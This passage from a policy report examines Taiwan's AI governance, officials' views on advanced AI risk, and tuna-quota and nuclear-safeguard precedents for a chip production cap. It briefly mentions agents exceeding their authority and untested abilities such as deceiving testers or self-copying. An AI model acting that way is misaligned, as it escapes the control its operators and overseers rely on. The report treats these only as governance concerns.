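Financial regulators are already writing more specific guidance on agents. In October 2026 the Financial Supervisory Commission opened a 30-day consultation on a paper that warned of agents drifting from their original purpose or exceeding their authority, according to UDN's *對代理AI使用風險設限 金管會發布金融業運用代理AI安全諮詢文件*. The paper grades risk on four levels, based on the sensitivity of the data, what the agent's actions affect and the extent of its abilities. An agent that summarises complaints would be at the lower end, and one that replies to customers would rank higher. Banks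 would have to be able to observe, limit, stop, reverse and trace what an agent does. Most banks are still testing agents, and the commission has set no date for formal guidelines, UDN reported.

MODA's cybersecurity agency is preparing its own guidance for release between the end of 2026 and early 2027, with about 60 to 70 security measures for large language models and agents. The guidance will cover design, development and use, according to UDN's *AI Agent 免成企業資安破口！資安署年底將推安全指引 揭4招防駭*.

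### What the framework cannot reach

Tseng and Cheng explain in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the framework, like the Act, does not directly bind companies. MODA's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* leaves each ministry to turn the principles into binding rules. If the Ministry of Economic Affairs filled in the form for the power company and then did nothing, the company could carry on as before.

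MODA also excludes developing and using AI for military purposes, which it leaves to defence law. Officials can therefore consider the danger a civilian agent poses to a military network, but the framework does not cover agents run by the armed forces.

The biggest gap for advanced AI risk is the same as in the Act. Every step starts from a use of AI in some industry, so a developer that is still training a model may have nothing to list. If the agent had broken into the grid from a developer's laboratory, the ministry might never have had to assess that risk beforehand. No step limits the size of a training run or the number of accelerators either.

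Training appears in two of the examples of severe harm. In the C4 example, which concerns copyright, creators lose their main income to generative AI trained on unauthorised content. In the C5 example, large-scale AI training raises data centres' energy use enough to affect national carbon targets. A determined ministry could perhaps treat a very large training run as a high-risk use on the basis of the C5 example and require prior approval, if it had a statute to rely on. But it would be regulating electricity and emissions, so a developer with enough clean power could still train a model of any size.

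The framework never mentions chips, but it raises computing power again under C2, where MODA is concerned that too few people have it. In its example of severe harm, a handful of organisations hold most of the computing resources, while small companies, research institutes and remote communities go without. The obvious remedy is to give more people access, which a ministry could do by building more computing capacity.

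## What Taiwanese leaders and officials have said about advanced AI

Lin Yi-jing, who was MODA's minister by April 2026, also worries about concentrated computing power. On 5 December 2024, when he was deputy minister, he told a conference in Brussels that the cost of AI models could leave a few giant companies in control of the technology. He also compared AI with the atom bomb and predicted that it would match human intelligence within two years.

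A digital minister does not set Taiwan's foreign or defence policy, so Lin's views cannot be taken as those of the president or the National Security Council. But his ministry wrote the risk framework, and he and Audrey Tang, an earlier digital minister, have both spoken at length to foreign audiences about the dangers of AI.

### Human-level AI

*數位發展部出席「2024國際人工智慧峰會」（The International AI Summit 2024）暨雙邊會議* (林, 張 and colleagues, 2025) is the official account of the Brussels trip, and Lin is its first author. He told his audience the story of Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb, then argued that AI systems work much like the brain and that their connections multiply ten or a hundred times a year. The two-year period in his forecast ends in December 2026.

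Lin saw two dangers in this, both economic. AI with greater cognitive abilities than humans could shut some people out of the economy, and a few companies could control the technology. He proposed international cooperation and local models that each country builds for its own industries, which were mild remedies for someone who expected human-level machines so soon. The delegation's recommendations were milder still, covering transparency, accountability and specialised models for fields such as semiconductors.

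MODA's English press release on the same speech, Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Deputy Minister Yi-Jing Lin Attend the International Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), leaves out the two-year forecast and the worry that AI might surpass people. Instead, it has Lin calling on democracies to work together so that nobody manipulates AI or uses it maliciously. Foreign readers would therefore have taken the speech to be mainly about misuse. The Chinese account is better evidence of what Lin thinks, since it is more detailed and appeared under his name.

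The NSTC's minister has said that AI must not control human destiny, but the agency's staff have been cautious about turning such principles into rules. *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025) reports on a visit to Amsterdam by Wang Kai-ping, an NSTC section chief. Wang described the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a Californian law of September 2025 on the largest models, but did not recommend an equivalent of either for Taiwan. Wang advised promoting the use of AI, offering companies guidance and tools before imposing hard rules, and developing local technology.

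Wang also gave the Californian threshold as 10²⁶ calculations *per second*, but the law counts the total calculations used in training. A company would need about 100 billion accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, to reach the rate in Wang's report. This is a small error in a long document, but it suggests that the agency was not yet familiar with computing thresholds.

### Misuse and attacks from China

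Taiwanese officials are more specific about the harm people do with AI, especially through fraud and Chinese interference. When the journalist Stephanie Flanders asked Tang, then digital minister, about China's next challenge to Taiwan, Tang set aside extinction risk to "just focus on the short term for now". According to a Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript, Tang then turned to generative AI and spear-phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message written for a particular victim. Such messages were costly to produce before generative AI.

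The government's research has similar priorities. According to MODA's April 2026 report to the legislature, the National Institute of Cyber Security ran a project on "AI threats" in 2025 that concentrated on detecting faked speech, text and video. The institute also tested tools for analysing online sources in the simplified characters used in China and the traditional ones used in Taiwan.

Taiwan has been willing to regulate large foreign companies over this kind of harm. In 2024, advertisements on Facebook and YouTube used a fake Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to sell cryptocurrency and shares. Tang described the response in an interview with Doom Debates (2026), an American programme about the risk of human extinction from AI. MODA texted 200,000 people chosen at random, and volunteers then discussed the problem in 45 online rooms of ten. Participants had to persuade the other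 nine people in their room before an idea could go forward. Officials used language models to combine the results, and Tang said the new rules passed within about four months.

Tang claimed that deepfake advertisements had since disappeared from both platforms in Taiwan. But by February 2026 MODA's scans were still finding an average of 382 fraudulent advertisements a week that impersonated someone, down from a peak of 38,139. In 2025 MODA fined Meta four times under the anti-fraud law, for a total of NT$18.5 million.

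Taiwan's government has imposed binding duties on some of the world's biggest technology companies, but it did so after many people had lost money to a fraud that anyone could see on their phone. Officials who wanted to limit the most capable AI models would have to persuade legislators to act before a comparable disaster.

### Growth and the calls for a slowdown

MODA's report to the legislature lists promoting the AI industry as one of four priorities, alongside cybersecurity, fighting fraud and digital government. MODA lends computing power to Taiwanese software companies from a pool of 40 accelerators, and planned to expand the pool to 140 during 2026. That is far too few to train a leading model, but the government is also encouraging private companies to build on a larger scale. In March 2026 the finance ministry added AI computing centres to the infrastructure projects that can qualify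 for tax breaks.

MODA's plans for AI agents are also mostly commercial. Its risk framework warns that agents may exceed their authority, but the report to the legislature mainly presents them as a product that Taiwanese software companies could export. A ministry can both promote and regulate a product, but this makes the same officials responsible for the industry's growth and for the warnings about it.

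When asked about the American calls to slow AI development, the NSTC's Su Chen-kang mentioned only Taiwan's own rule-writing, an answer consistent with either supporting or opposing a slowdown. The MODA official who promised in March not to "pull on the reins" sounded more opposed to one, but was talking about the risk framework's effect on Taiwanese industry, not the pace of the leading laboratories.

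### Tang's signature on the extinction statement

In May 2023 Tang signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, drafted the statement to open up discussion and to show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. Tang was among the first signatories and is listed in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) as Minister of Digital Affairs and chair of the National Institute of Cyber Security.

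The signature did not commit Taiwan's government to anything. People signed the statement as individuals, with their titles listed to identify them. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, only heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are presumed to have the authority to conclude any treaty for their state, so a digital minister would need written authority.

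A government can also bind itself with a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its leaders' announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The announcements concerned a specific action, and the court found that France had intended to be bound. The 2023 statement contains no specific action, so even a president's signature would have created no duty.

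The signature shows that a serving Taiwanese minister could publicly put AI in the same class as nuclear war. Tang later became ambassador-at-large for cyberspace governance, so the view evidently did not keep Tang from receiving another government title. By contrast, Taiwan signed the Freedom Online Coalition's statement on AI and human rights as a government, but the subject of that statement was much less alarming.

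Tang has explained signing the statement in different ways. In an undated comment, Tang said that it compared "the abuses of AI" with pandemics and nuclear proliferation. Tang thought these three risks were of similar size and that climate change was a larger one. The comment emphasises misuse, though the statement's wording also covers AI that nobody controls.

In the *Doom Debates* interview, Tang instead described signing the statement as a way to point out that people know "almost nothing about the actual shape of AI risks". By comparison, Tang said, Taiwan had learned from the SARS epidemic and so was better prepared for COVID-19, and the world understands fairly well how a nuclear war might start. Tang still stood by the statement but added that "mitigating" has to start with "measuring".

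### What Tang has argued since

A few months after signing, Tang went to Washington and called for AI development to move from a "performance race" to a "safety race". According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023), this would include evaluating the most advanced models and letting the public help decide how AI develops. In the ministry's *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang said there should be "no trade-offs between progress and safety".

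A chip cap is a trade-off of this kind, because producers give up output to make everyone safer. Tang has since told *Doom Debates* why politicians find such trade-offs hard to keep. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Tang said, anyone who wanted stronger cockpit doors would have had to spend millions or billions, and could have shown only that "nothing happens". Tang expects governments to spend less and less on such measures, and therefore prefers safety work that brings visible benefits along the way, such as less political polarisation. On that reasoning, Taiwan would find a cap difficult to maintain, because it would lose sales every year in order to prevent a disaster that people would never see.

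In February 2025 Tang argued that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration out of concern for security. Tang rejected the view that the two governments had put progress ahead of safety, writing that "the opposite is true". Britain had complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had warned in Paris that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Tang warned that cheap, capable models could let small groups carry out large attacks, and saw an opportunity for Taiwan's cybersecurity companies.

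This is a fair reading of Britain's refusal. It is much less convincing for the United States, because Vance also warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Tang's article is better evidence that Tang wanted Taiwan to offer its partners its experience with cyberattacks and foreign interference.

The *Doom Debates* interview went further into loss of control. The host, Liron Shapira, asked for Tang's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Tang answered "Not A Number", a computing term for an undefined result, and offered a formula:

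risk = capability ÷ visibility

Tang said that AI capability is rising quickly but nobody can reliably interpret what happens inside the leading models, so calculating the risk is like dividing by zero. Tang put the possible range at 0 to 100 percent. Shapira objected that even a very uncertain person can reject some numbers, such as one in a million. Tang would neither reject that figure nor agree that the risk was above 1 percent, but did put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50 percent.

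Shapira was right to press the point. Tang accepted that researchers can measure some of a model's internals, so visibility is low but not zero. Dividing by a small number gives a large result rather than an undefined one, so Tang's formula suggests that the risk is high. A government deciding whether to accept a costly limit also needs a narrower range than "0 to 100 percent", even if it is rough, because that range would justify anything from doing nothing to a complete ban.

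Tang's practical demand was much firmer than the estimate. Tang compared current models to a wooden Trojan horse whose contents nobody can see, and wanted a "glass horse", a system people can inspect, "as a condition of deployment". Since Tang also thinks nobody can reliably interpret today's leading models, this condition would keep most of them off the market. It is far stricter than anything in the AI Basic Act, but it would restrict only the release of models, so companies could still buy accelerators and train new ones.

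Tang and Shapira disagreed most about whether the world will get a warning. Shapira fears that AI could improve itself too fast for people to correct a mistake. Tang also expects sudden jumps, but thinks the first harm will be local, like a small epidemic that prepares a country for a pandemic. Governments could wait for early accidents and then tighten their rules if Tang is right, but would need a limit in place before anyone had seen the danger if Shapira is.

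Tang also praised the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, because governments set a deadline for ending harmful refrigerants before industry had replacements. The treaty limits production internationally, but Tang raised it as a model for changing social media algorithms. Tang's wider aim is to spread out computing power, as personal computers did when they replaced terminals connected to one large machine. A cap on AI chip output might serve that aim if it restrained the largest data centres. If it only made AI chips scarce and expensive, the richest companies would probably outbid everyone else.

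### What the AI Evaluation Center tests

In 2023 Tang said that the government was planning a certification and evaluation centre "to highlight upcoming threats", according to a transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). MODA opened the AI Evaluation Center that December, putting Tang's emphasis on measurement into practice. The centre's work is a useful check on officials' statements because it shows which dangers the government has paid people to look for.

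The centre began with ten categories for testing language models, which 林 and 鍾 (2024), in *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI評測合作議題及參與「Big Data and AI World 2024」研討會參訪交流報告*, list as follows:

- safety, security and resilience
- accuracy and reliability
- fairness and privacy
- transparency, explainability and accountability

The centre has concentrated on whether a model is reliable and suits Taiwan, though safety and security could in principle include tests for dangerous abilities. Its staff used local vocabulary and cultural references to test fairness and accuracy. By the end of 2025 they had tested 90 products and models that companies submitted, and had also chosen 77 open-source language models to test. They tested these models with questions from Taiwan's university entrance exam and questions about Taiwanese values. MODA wanted the number of open-source models tested to reach 145 by the end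 of 2026.

MODA told legislators that publishing these results would help companies choose a suitable model and waste less money on trial and error. A good exam score does not show whether a model would deceive its testers, help someone make a weapon or copy itself to another computer. MODA's account of the centre's work describes no tests for these abilities.

The centre also does not seem to test the most capable models systematically. Its own programme covers open-source models, while leading American developers keep their strongest models closed. Some of the 90 submitted products may run on closed models, but testing a company's chatbot would reveal little about what the underlying model could do without its safeguards. The centre would probably need the developer's cooperation to find that out.

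Testing open models is still worthwhile, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A Taiwanese bank or school is also more likely to adapt one than to build its own. But the centre does a different job from the one Tang described in Washington.

Its foreign contacts fit the same pattern. On a trip to London in March 2024, MODA officials visited Britain's measurement laboratory, its standards institution and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. They also met an engineer from Google DeepMind, but the itinerary did not include Britain's AI Safety Institute. The centre has since worked with a French laboratory on how well AI understands dialects and proverbs. But Lin met the heads of the American and British safety institutes in Brussels in December 2024, so Taiwanese officials could get access to such institutes.

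### What the record shows about a chip cap

Several statements would support some kind of limit on AI, but none concerns the number of chips a factory may make. Tang has called extinction risk a global priority and wants developers to make their models open to inspection before release, and the NSTC's minister thinks people must stay in control. An official who wanted Taiwan to accept a cap on chip output could cite these statements, but someone could agree with all of them and still prefer to regulate models and not hardware.

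The evidence of opposition is also indirect. The government wants more computing power at home and has used tax breaks to get it, and Premier Cho Jung-tai's AI guideline is mainly a plan for growth. A government can build data centres for its own people and still agree to limit the world's total chip output, especially if the agreement gives it a generous share. The two would conflict only if the limit were very tight or left Taiwan too few chips.

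Lin's speech in Brussels, his ministry's report to the legislature and Wang's advice from Amsterdam contain no argument for or against the cap. This may be because nobody asked. No government has formally proposed a cap to Taipei, and ministries seldom comment on hypothetical treaties. Chip production is also outside MODA's remit, so Lin would have had good reason to leave the subject to the economic affairs ministry or the president.

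Taiwan's exclusion from the summits and the UN probably accounts for some of the silence, since its officials have had few occasions to negotiate over advanced AI. It does not explain why Lin, speaking in Brussels to an audience that included European officials, proposed local models instead of making an urgent appeal. His view of AI's progress would have justified one, but the panel was about fair access to AI, and a call to restrict chips would have been odd there.

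Officials may also be more interested in other parts of AI policy. When MODA brought in outside experts in October 2025, they discussed how Taiwan could build AI around its own culture, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *International AI Expert Exchange*. In January 2026 its staff met Arisa Ema, a Japanese scholar who had served on a UN advisory body on AI, and talked about civic technology, public participation and how Taiwanese and Japanese governance differ. Even the programme for the GIS NTU Convention Center's *Advanced AI Safety Forum (2026)* (2026), planned for 28 August in Taipei, was mostly about cybersecurity and compliance in banks and insurers. State-backed institutes were due to take part, and an American researcher was to speak about "red lines" for advanced AI. The subject can therefore be discussed, but it has been a small part of the conversation.

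Industrial interest is a plausible explanation. Chips bring Taiwan income and give other governments a reason to care about its security, so offering early to make fewer of them would give up bargaining power without getting anything in return. It is also the hardest explanation to prove, because an official who opposed a cap to protect TSMC's sales would have little reason to say so before anyone had proposed one.

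Taiwan's response to a formal request would help to separate these explanations. If exclusion is the main cause of the silence, Taipei would probably welcome the invitation and ask to join the talks. If officials have simply not thought about a cap, they would probably send the question to a committee and take months to answer. If the government is protecting its industry, it would more likely ask about Taiwan's share of the permitted output, compensation for TSMC and what TSMC's competitors had agreed to.

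## Accepting quotas under another name: trade and tuna fishing

In tuna fishing, Taiwan has already bargained over its share of an international limit on output. Its government accepts catch quotas from several fisheries commissions whose founding treaties it cannot join as a state. In 2005 the Atlantic commission cut one of those quotas by more than two-thirds because Taiwanese boats had broken the rules, and Taiwan scrapped part of its fleet to get the quota back.

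These commissions avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state by giving it a different legal label. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members and settles their disputes, does the same.

### Joining the WTO as a customs territory

Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement allows a state or a "separate customs territory" to apply to join. A customs territory must have "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations" and over the other matters the agreement covers. Taiwan sets its own tariffs and runs its own customs service, so it met this test without anyone having to decide whether it was a state.

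Taiwan joined the WTO on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a list of the main islands its government controls. Other members usually call it Chinese Taipei, as they do in APEC. Beijing also cared about the order of entry. Governments had agreed in 1992 that China should join the world trade system first, and China entered the WTO three weeks before Taiwan.

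Taiwan has the same basic rights and duties in the WTO as members that are states, and it can take on new duties the same way. Bahamas Trade Info's *Chinese Taipei formally accepts Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, bringing tally to 90* (2025) reports that Taiwan's representative, Chang-Fa Lo, gave its formal acceptance of the agreement to the WTO's director-general on 18 February 2025. Because the WTO receives these acceptances itself, Taiwan did not need the UN Secretary-General to accept the document.

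The WTO is only a partial precedent for a chip cap, since its rules mostly concern tariffs, subsidies and other trade policies. Unlike fisheries commissions, it does not set a maximum output for each member.

### What a fishing entity is

Tuna cross oceans, so a catch limit can fail if one large fleet ignores it. Taiwan has one of the world's largest long-distance fleets, and the governments that negotiated the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 needed a way to cover it. A draft published by the United Nations applied the agreement, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". An entity can qualify without other countries recognising its government.

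The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) has one of the most detailed versions of this arrangement. Article 34 of WCPFC's *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks* lists the governments that could sign it in 2000, including China but not Taiwan. Annex I lets a fishing entity agree to follow the convention's rules by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, New Zealand's government. The commitment takes effect 30 days later, and nearly everything in the convention about "members of the Commission" then also applies to the fishing entity.

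Taiwan's representative signed an arrangement on 5 September 2000, the day the convention opened for signature. On 2 November 2004 Taiwan informed New Zealand that it had completed its domestic procedures and accepted the rules, according to WCPFC's *Status of the Convention on the Conservation and Management* (2024). China joined the same day, and the timing was presumably deliberate. New Zealand lists China in its table of countries and records Taiwan's commitment in a note underneath.

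This resembles the written acceptance in Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, except that Taiwan also gets a vote. The commission normally decides by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects, so Taiwan can hold up a proposal just as China or Japan can. If consensus fails, a substantive decision needs a three-quarters majority in each of two groups. One group is the members of a Pacific islands' fisheries agency, and the other is everyone else, including Taiwan. At least three members of one group must vote against a proposal to defeat it, so Taiwan would need at least two allies.

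A decision becomes binding after 60 days. A member that voted against it, or missed the meeting, has 30 days to request a review by a panel of three experts. It can argue that the decision breaks the convention or unjustifiably discriminates against it "in form or in fact". No member has to apply the decision while the panel considers the case. This gives Taiwan some protection if other members single it out.

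Disputes between states follow the procedures of the Fish Stocks Agreement, which can lead to international courts that are open mainly to states. If a dispute involves a fishing entity, Annex I instead lets either side demand final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. In principle, Taiwan and China could therefore take each other to arbitration over tuna.

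Taiwan lacks a few of the rights that a state has. Only the convention's parties can supply the chair and vice-chair, choose the headquarters and appoint the executive director. Annex I also provides that its rules on participation apply "solely for the purposes of this Convention", so Taiwan cannot cite them to claim a right to join anything else. These restrictions probably made the arrangement easier for Beijing to accept.

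### The same method in other oceans

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) manages tuna in the eastern Pacific. Under its *Antigua Convention*, a fishing entity can express its "firm commitment" to the convention and to the commission's conservation measures by signing an instrument, sending a written communication, or both. The entity's boats must have fished for the relevant stocks in the four years before governments adopted the convention.

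The head of TECRO signed an instrument for Taiwan on 14 November 2003, the day the United States and several others signed the convention. The United States is the depositary, so TECRO could handle the paperwork in Washington. Taiwan gave its written commitment on 17 August 2010, ten days before the convention came into force. The commission calls Taiwan a "full member" that "may not become a Party".

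Taiwan deposited its instrument for the South Pacific fisheries convention on 24 August 2012, the day the convention came into force. According to SPRFMO, the regional fisheries organisation, Taiwan's commitment took effect a month later, while China's approval took effect only in July 2013. Beijing therefore does not always insist on joining before Taiwan.

Taiwan also helped negotiate the North Pacific fisheries convention and was the third to sign it, after the United States and Japan. As in the western Pacific, it can vote but cannot serve as chair, the Taipei Times reported in 2013.

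The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) treats Taiwan much worse. It is a body of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and follows UN practice, so Taiwan is not a member. For 2026 to 2028 the IOTC sets binding bigeye limits for its members, then "shall request Taiwan, Province of China" to keep its catch to 13,211 tonnes a year. That is about 14 percent of the total and more than the limits for China and Japan combined. The commission applies the same rules on overfishing to Taiwan as to its members, but gives it no vote and uses a name that Taipei rejects. A chip cap run by a UN agency could easily end up with a similar arrangement.

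### How the Atlantic commission cut Taiwan's quota

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) is based on a 1966 treaty open to members of the UN and its specialised agencies. ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2006-07* (2007) lists 43 parties at the end of 2006, including China but not Taiwan. Taiwan took part as a cooperating fishing entity, with weaker formal rights than in the Pacific.

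ICCAT's early wording reflected this. For 2001, China "shall limit" its catch of bigeye, a valuable tuna often eaten as sashimi, to 4,000 tonnes, while ICCAT (2000) decided to "request" that Taiwan keep to 16,500 tonnes. But Taiwan had the larger fishery, so its compliance mattered more for the bigeye stock. ICCAT's scientists later advised that the total catch should not exceed 90,000 tonnes a year, and ICCAT (2004) used that figure in a new multi-year programme for bigeye.

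In 2004 ICCAT formally identified Taiwan as a rule-breaker, based on data from ICCAT members and cooperating governments. The charges were excessive catches and "laundering", which in fishing means disguising where fish came from or which boat caught them. ICCAT asked Taiwan to correct this. At a meeting in Seville a year later, the members concluded that Taiwan had done too little and was failing to control its large boats.

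ICCAT (2005) set Taiwan's limit on bigeye tuna for 2006 at 4,600 tonnes, in two parts. Sixty boats fishing for albacore, another tuna, could land a combined total of up to 1,300 tonnes of bigeye caught by accident. No more than 15 boats could fish for bigeye deliberately, with a limit of 220 tonnes each, or 3,300 tonnes altogether. Taiwan had to remove every other large boat from ICCAT's list of vessels allowed to fish in the Atlantic.

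Taiwan also had to scrap 160 large boats by the end of 2006, 40 more than it had already promised, and keep them from fishing in the meantime. If it failed to meet the conditions or otherwise correct the problem, ICCAT would decide on trade restrictions against it. These could close export markets to Taiwanese fish and so make overfishing less profitable.

ICCAT's secretariat sent out the Seville decisions on 14 December 2005 and asked fishing entities and others outside the treaty to cooperate. No party objected during the six-month waiting period, and the decisions came into force on 13 June 2006. Taiwan's list of the 15 boats was due much sooner, on 20 December 2005. Taiwan was not a party to the treaty and had to act before the decisions took effect, so it was responding mainly to the threat of losing quota and trade.

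On 1 December 2005 Tsay Tzu-yaw, Taiwan's director of deep-sea fisheries, told American officials that the sanctions were too severe and that Taiwan had not decided how to respond. The Americans urged Taiwan to stay in ICCAT and try to satisfy it, according to a diplomatic cable in *Cablegate*, a collection on the New Zealand news site Scoop. Their advice suggests that they thought Taiwan might leave.

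### How inspectors checked the catch

Checks on the 15 bigeye boats began at sea. Each boat reported its catch to the Taiwanese authorities every day, by radio or satellite tracking system, and had to carry an observer for the whole campaign. The boats could not transfer fish to other ships at sea, where a carrier might mix catches and hide their origin. They had to land or transfer the fish at Cape Town in South Africa or Las Palmas in Spain's Canary Islands.

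Each boat had to visit one of these ports every three months. Taiwanese officials inspected the boat there together with officials of the port's government, and the inspection report had to reach ICCAT within a week. A captain who underreported the catch would therefore have to fool an observer and two sets of inspectors. Once a boat had caught its 220 tonnes, it had to return to its home port.

The checks were weaker elsewhere in the fleet. Observers generally had to cover at least 5 percent of fishing effort on Taiwan's Atlantic longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks. The 60 albacore boats could land 28 percent of the bigeye limit without the full observer coverage that ICCAT demanded for the other 15 boats. ICCAT also wanted Taiwan to sample 5 to 10 percent of its catch in port, track boats of 20 metres or more by satellite, and put observers on transport ships.

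Taiwanese companies also owned boats that flew other countries' flags, so counting fish only on Taiwanese-registered boats would have missed some of the problem. ICCAT required Taiwan to identify these boats, report who profited from them and cut financial ties with illegal operators. Taiwan also had to investigate alleged laundering going back to 2003.

### How Taiwan got the quota back

On 22 September 2006 Taiwanese officials presented their progress to William Hogarth, the American who chaired ICCAT, and asked for their old quota back. Hogarth was pleased but would not predict how much they would get, and he urged tighter control of the fleet, according to another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

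ICCAT met in Dubrovnik that November and found that Taiwan had satisfied the conditions. ICCAT (2006) recognised with satisfaction that Taiwan had cooperated, greatly reduced its fleet and made important progress. The special limit had applied only to 2006, and the new decision replaced the one from Seville. Taiwan could fish more again, but the restrictions on its number of boats had no end date.

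| Condition for bigeye boats | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of boats | 15 | 64, falling to 60 from 2008 |
| Quota for each boat | 220 tonnes | Individual quotas, with no size given |
| Observers | Full coverage | 10 percent coverage for each boat |
| Catch reports from boats | Daily | Daily |
| Taiwan's catch reports to ICCAT | Every three months | Every six months |
| Transfers at sea | Banned | Banned until a new ICCAT observer programme began |

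ICCAT's own decisions confirm the cut, its conditions and its end, but the Dubrovnik decision gives no tonnage for the restored quota. An American cable published by Scoop puts it at 14,900 tonnes, which would make the 2006 cut about 69 percent. The same cable reports that Taiwan had recalled 34 boats from the Atlantic and dismantled 160. Taiwanese officials told the Americans that the vote was unanimous and thanked them for helping to broker the deal.

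The case is good evidence that an international body can make Taiwan reduce its output without recognising it as a state, but weaker evidence that catches came to be reported honestly. ICCAT relied heavily on data Taiwan submitted, and in 2007 it still wanted illegal fishing investigated further. Taiwan also had a powerful ally in the negotiations, and it might not have one in a dispute over chips if Washington wanted more chips.

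Other commissions have handled smaller breaches more simply. In 2002, Taiwan joined the extended commission of the CCSBT, the body responsible for southern bluefin tuna, with a limit of 1,140 tonnes a year. It exceeded that limit by 158 tonnes in 2004, so its limit for 2005 fell to 982 tonnes, according to a CCSBT report on the Taiwanese fishery. Taiwan divided its quota among boats, which had to register with an industry association and get government approval before fishing.

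ICCAT has since moved closer to the Pacific model. As part of a wider revision of the treaty, an ICCAT working group drafted rules on fishing entities, including a clause on disputes. The amending protocol, published by the UK government (2023), calls a resolution on fishing entities' participation an "integral" part of the changes.

### What would carry over to chips

A chip cap could be structured like a tuna quota. Negotiators would set a total and give Taiwan a share. The WCPFC's convention lists factors to consider in dividing a catch, including past catches, each participant's compliance record and the accuracy of its data. Similar criteria for chips would at first favour Taiwan, the largest producer, and would give it a reason to report honestly. Quotas can also be transferred or adjusted. WCPFC records show a one-off transfer of 500 tonnes of bigeye from Japan to China, and an increase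 in Taiwan's limit from 10,481 to 10,691 tonnes for 2025.

Reporting would transfer well too. Taiwan could give each plant its own quota, as it does with boats, and inspectors could check the plant's reports against their own counts. Chips would be easier to count in one respect, because inspectors would have a handful of fixed plants to cover instead of hundreds of boats spread across an ocean. But fisheries inspectors could do much of their work in South Africa and Spain, while chip inspectors would need access to plants in Taiwan that hold some of the world's most valuable trade secrets. Taipei and Beijing might also argue over who could let them in.

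TSMC's foreign plants resemble the foreign-flagged boats. A limit on production in Taiwan would not cover a TSMC plant in Arizona, so the company could move some of its growth abroad unless the host country also had a limit. ICCAT had to deal with both the boats' registration and their ownership. Negotiators of a chip cap would have to decide whether a chip counted against the quota of the place where it was made or the place where the plant's owner was based.

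Sanctions are harder to carry over from tuna to chips. Countries that refused Taiwanese tuna could buy fish from other fleets, but countries that refused Taiwanese AI chips would hurt themselves, because they would have trouble finding substitutes. They could still withhold chipmaking machines and memory from TSMC. Deducting excess output from the next year's quota, as with southern bluefin tuna, would hurt both sides less and so be a more believable threat.

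Taiwan also has far more at stake in chips than in tuna. It could scrap 160 fishing boats without weakening its defence or most of its economy. Cutting its AI chip output by 69 percent would threaten its largest company and might reduce other countries' interest in protecting the island. Taipei would probably demand much stronger guarantees than it has from the tuna commissions, including a say in the rules and an independent way to settle disputes.

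Beijing's tolerance may be the hardest part of the tuna arrangement to reproduce in a chip agreement. China fishes for some of the same tuna, so it benefits when Taiwan's fleet stays within a limit, and a seat for "Chinese Taipei" at a fisheries meeting attracts little attention. Beijing might also like Taiwan to make fewer advanced chips. But foreign governments would have to accept Taipei's authority over a strategic industry on the island, which bears much more directly on the sovereignty dispute than its authority over boats on the high seas. The WTO's category of customs territory is closer to what a chip agreement would need, because it is based on a government's control of its own economy.

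## Following rules from outside: nuclear inspections and the ozone treaty

Taiwan has accepted inspections since the 1960s from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. By its own account, it has also followed the rules of the Montreal Protocol since 1989. This 1987 treaty caps production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Taiwan has no seat in the IAEA and cannot join the treaty, whereas it can attend most of the tuna commissions that limit its catch and can vote in the Pacific.

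Taiwan's military worked towards a nuclear weapon for about two decades despite repeated inspections, and it stopped for good only after the United States intervened in 1988. Taiwan's record on ozone looks much better, but outsiders did not inspect it in the same way.

### The three-way nuclear agreement

The nuclear inspections began after the United States agreed in July 1955 to supply Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material for peaceful use, on the condition that American officials could check how Taiwan used them. In September 1964 the two governments handed the inspections to the IAEA under a three-way agreement, which they replaced in 1971 with the one that still applies. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) contains the full terms. Specialists usually call the agreement by its document number, INFCIRC/158.

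Under the agreement, the IAEA keeps an inventory of the nuclear material, equipment and facilities that Taiwan received from the United States, along with any nuclear material that Taiwan produced or processed with them. Taipei promises not to use anything on the inventory for a military purpose, and the IAEA agrees to verify this. The United States suspended its own right to inspect an item while the item is on the inventory.

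If an American company ships uranium fuel to a reactor in Taiwan, the two governments normally have two weeks after the fuel arrives to notify the IAEA. The IAEA then has 30 days to add it to the inventory or explain that it cannot safeguard the fuel. In the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Taiwan must report the plutonium, but the agreement treats it as part of the inventory from the moment it forms. If Taipei and the IAEA calculate different amounts, the IAEA's figure stands until they agree.

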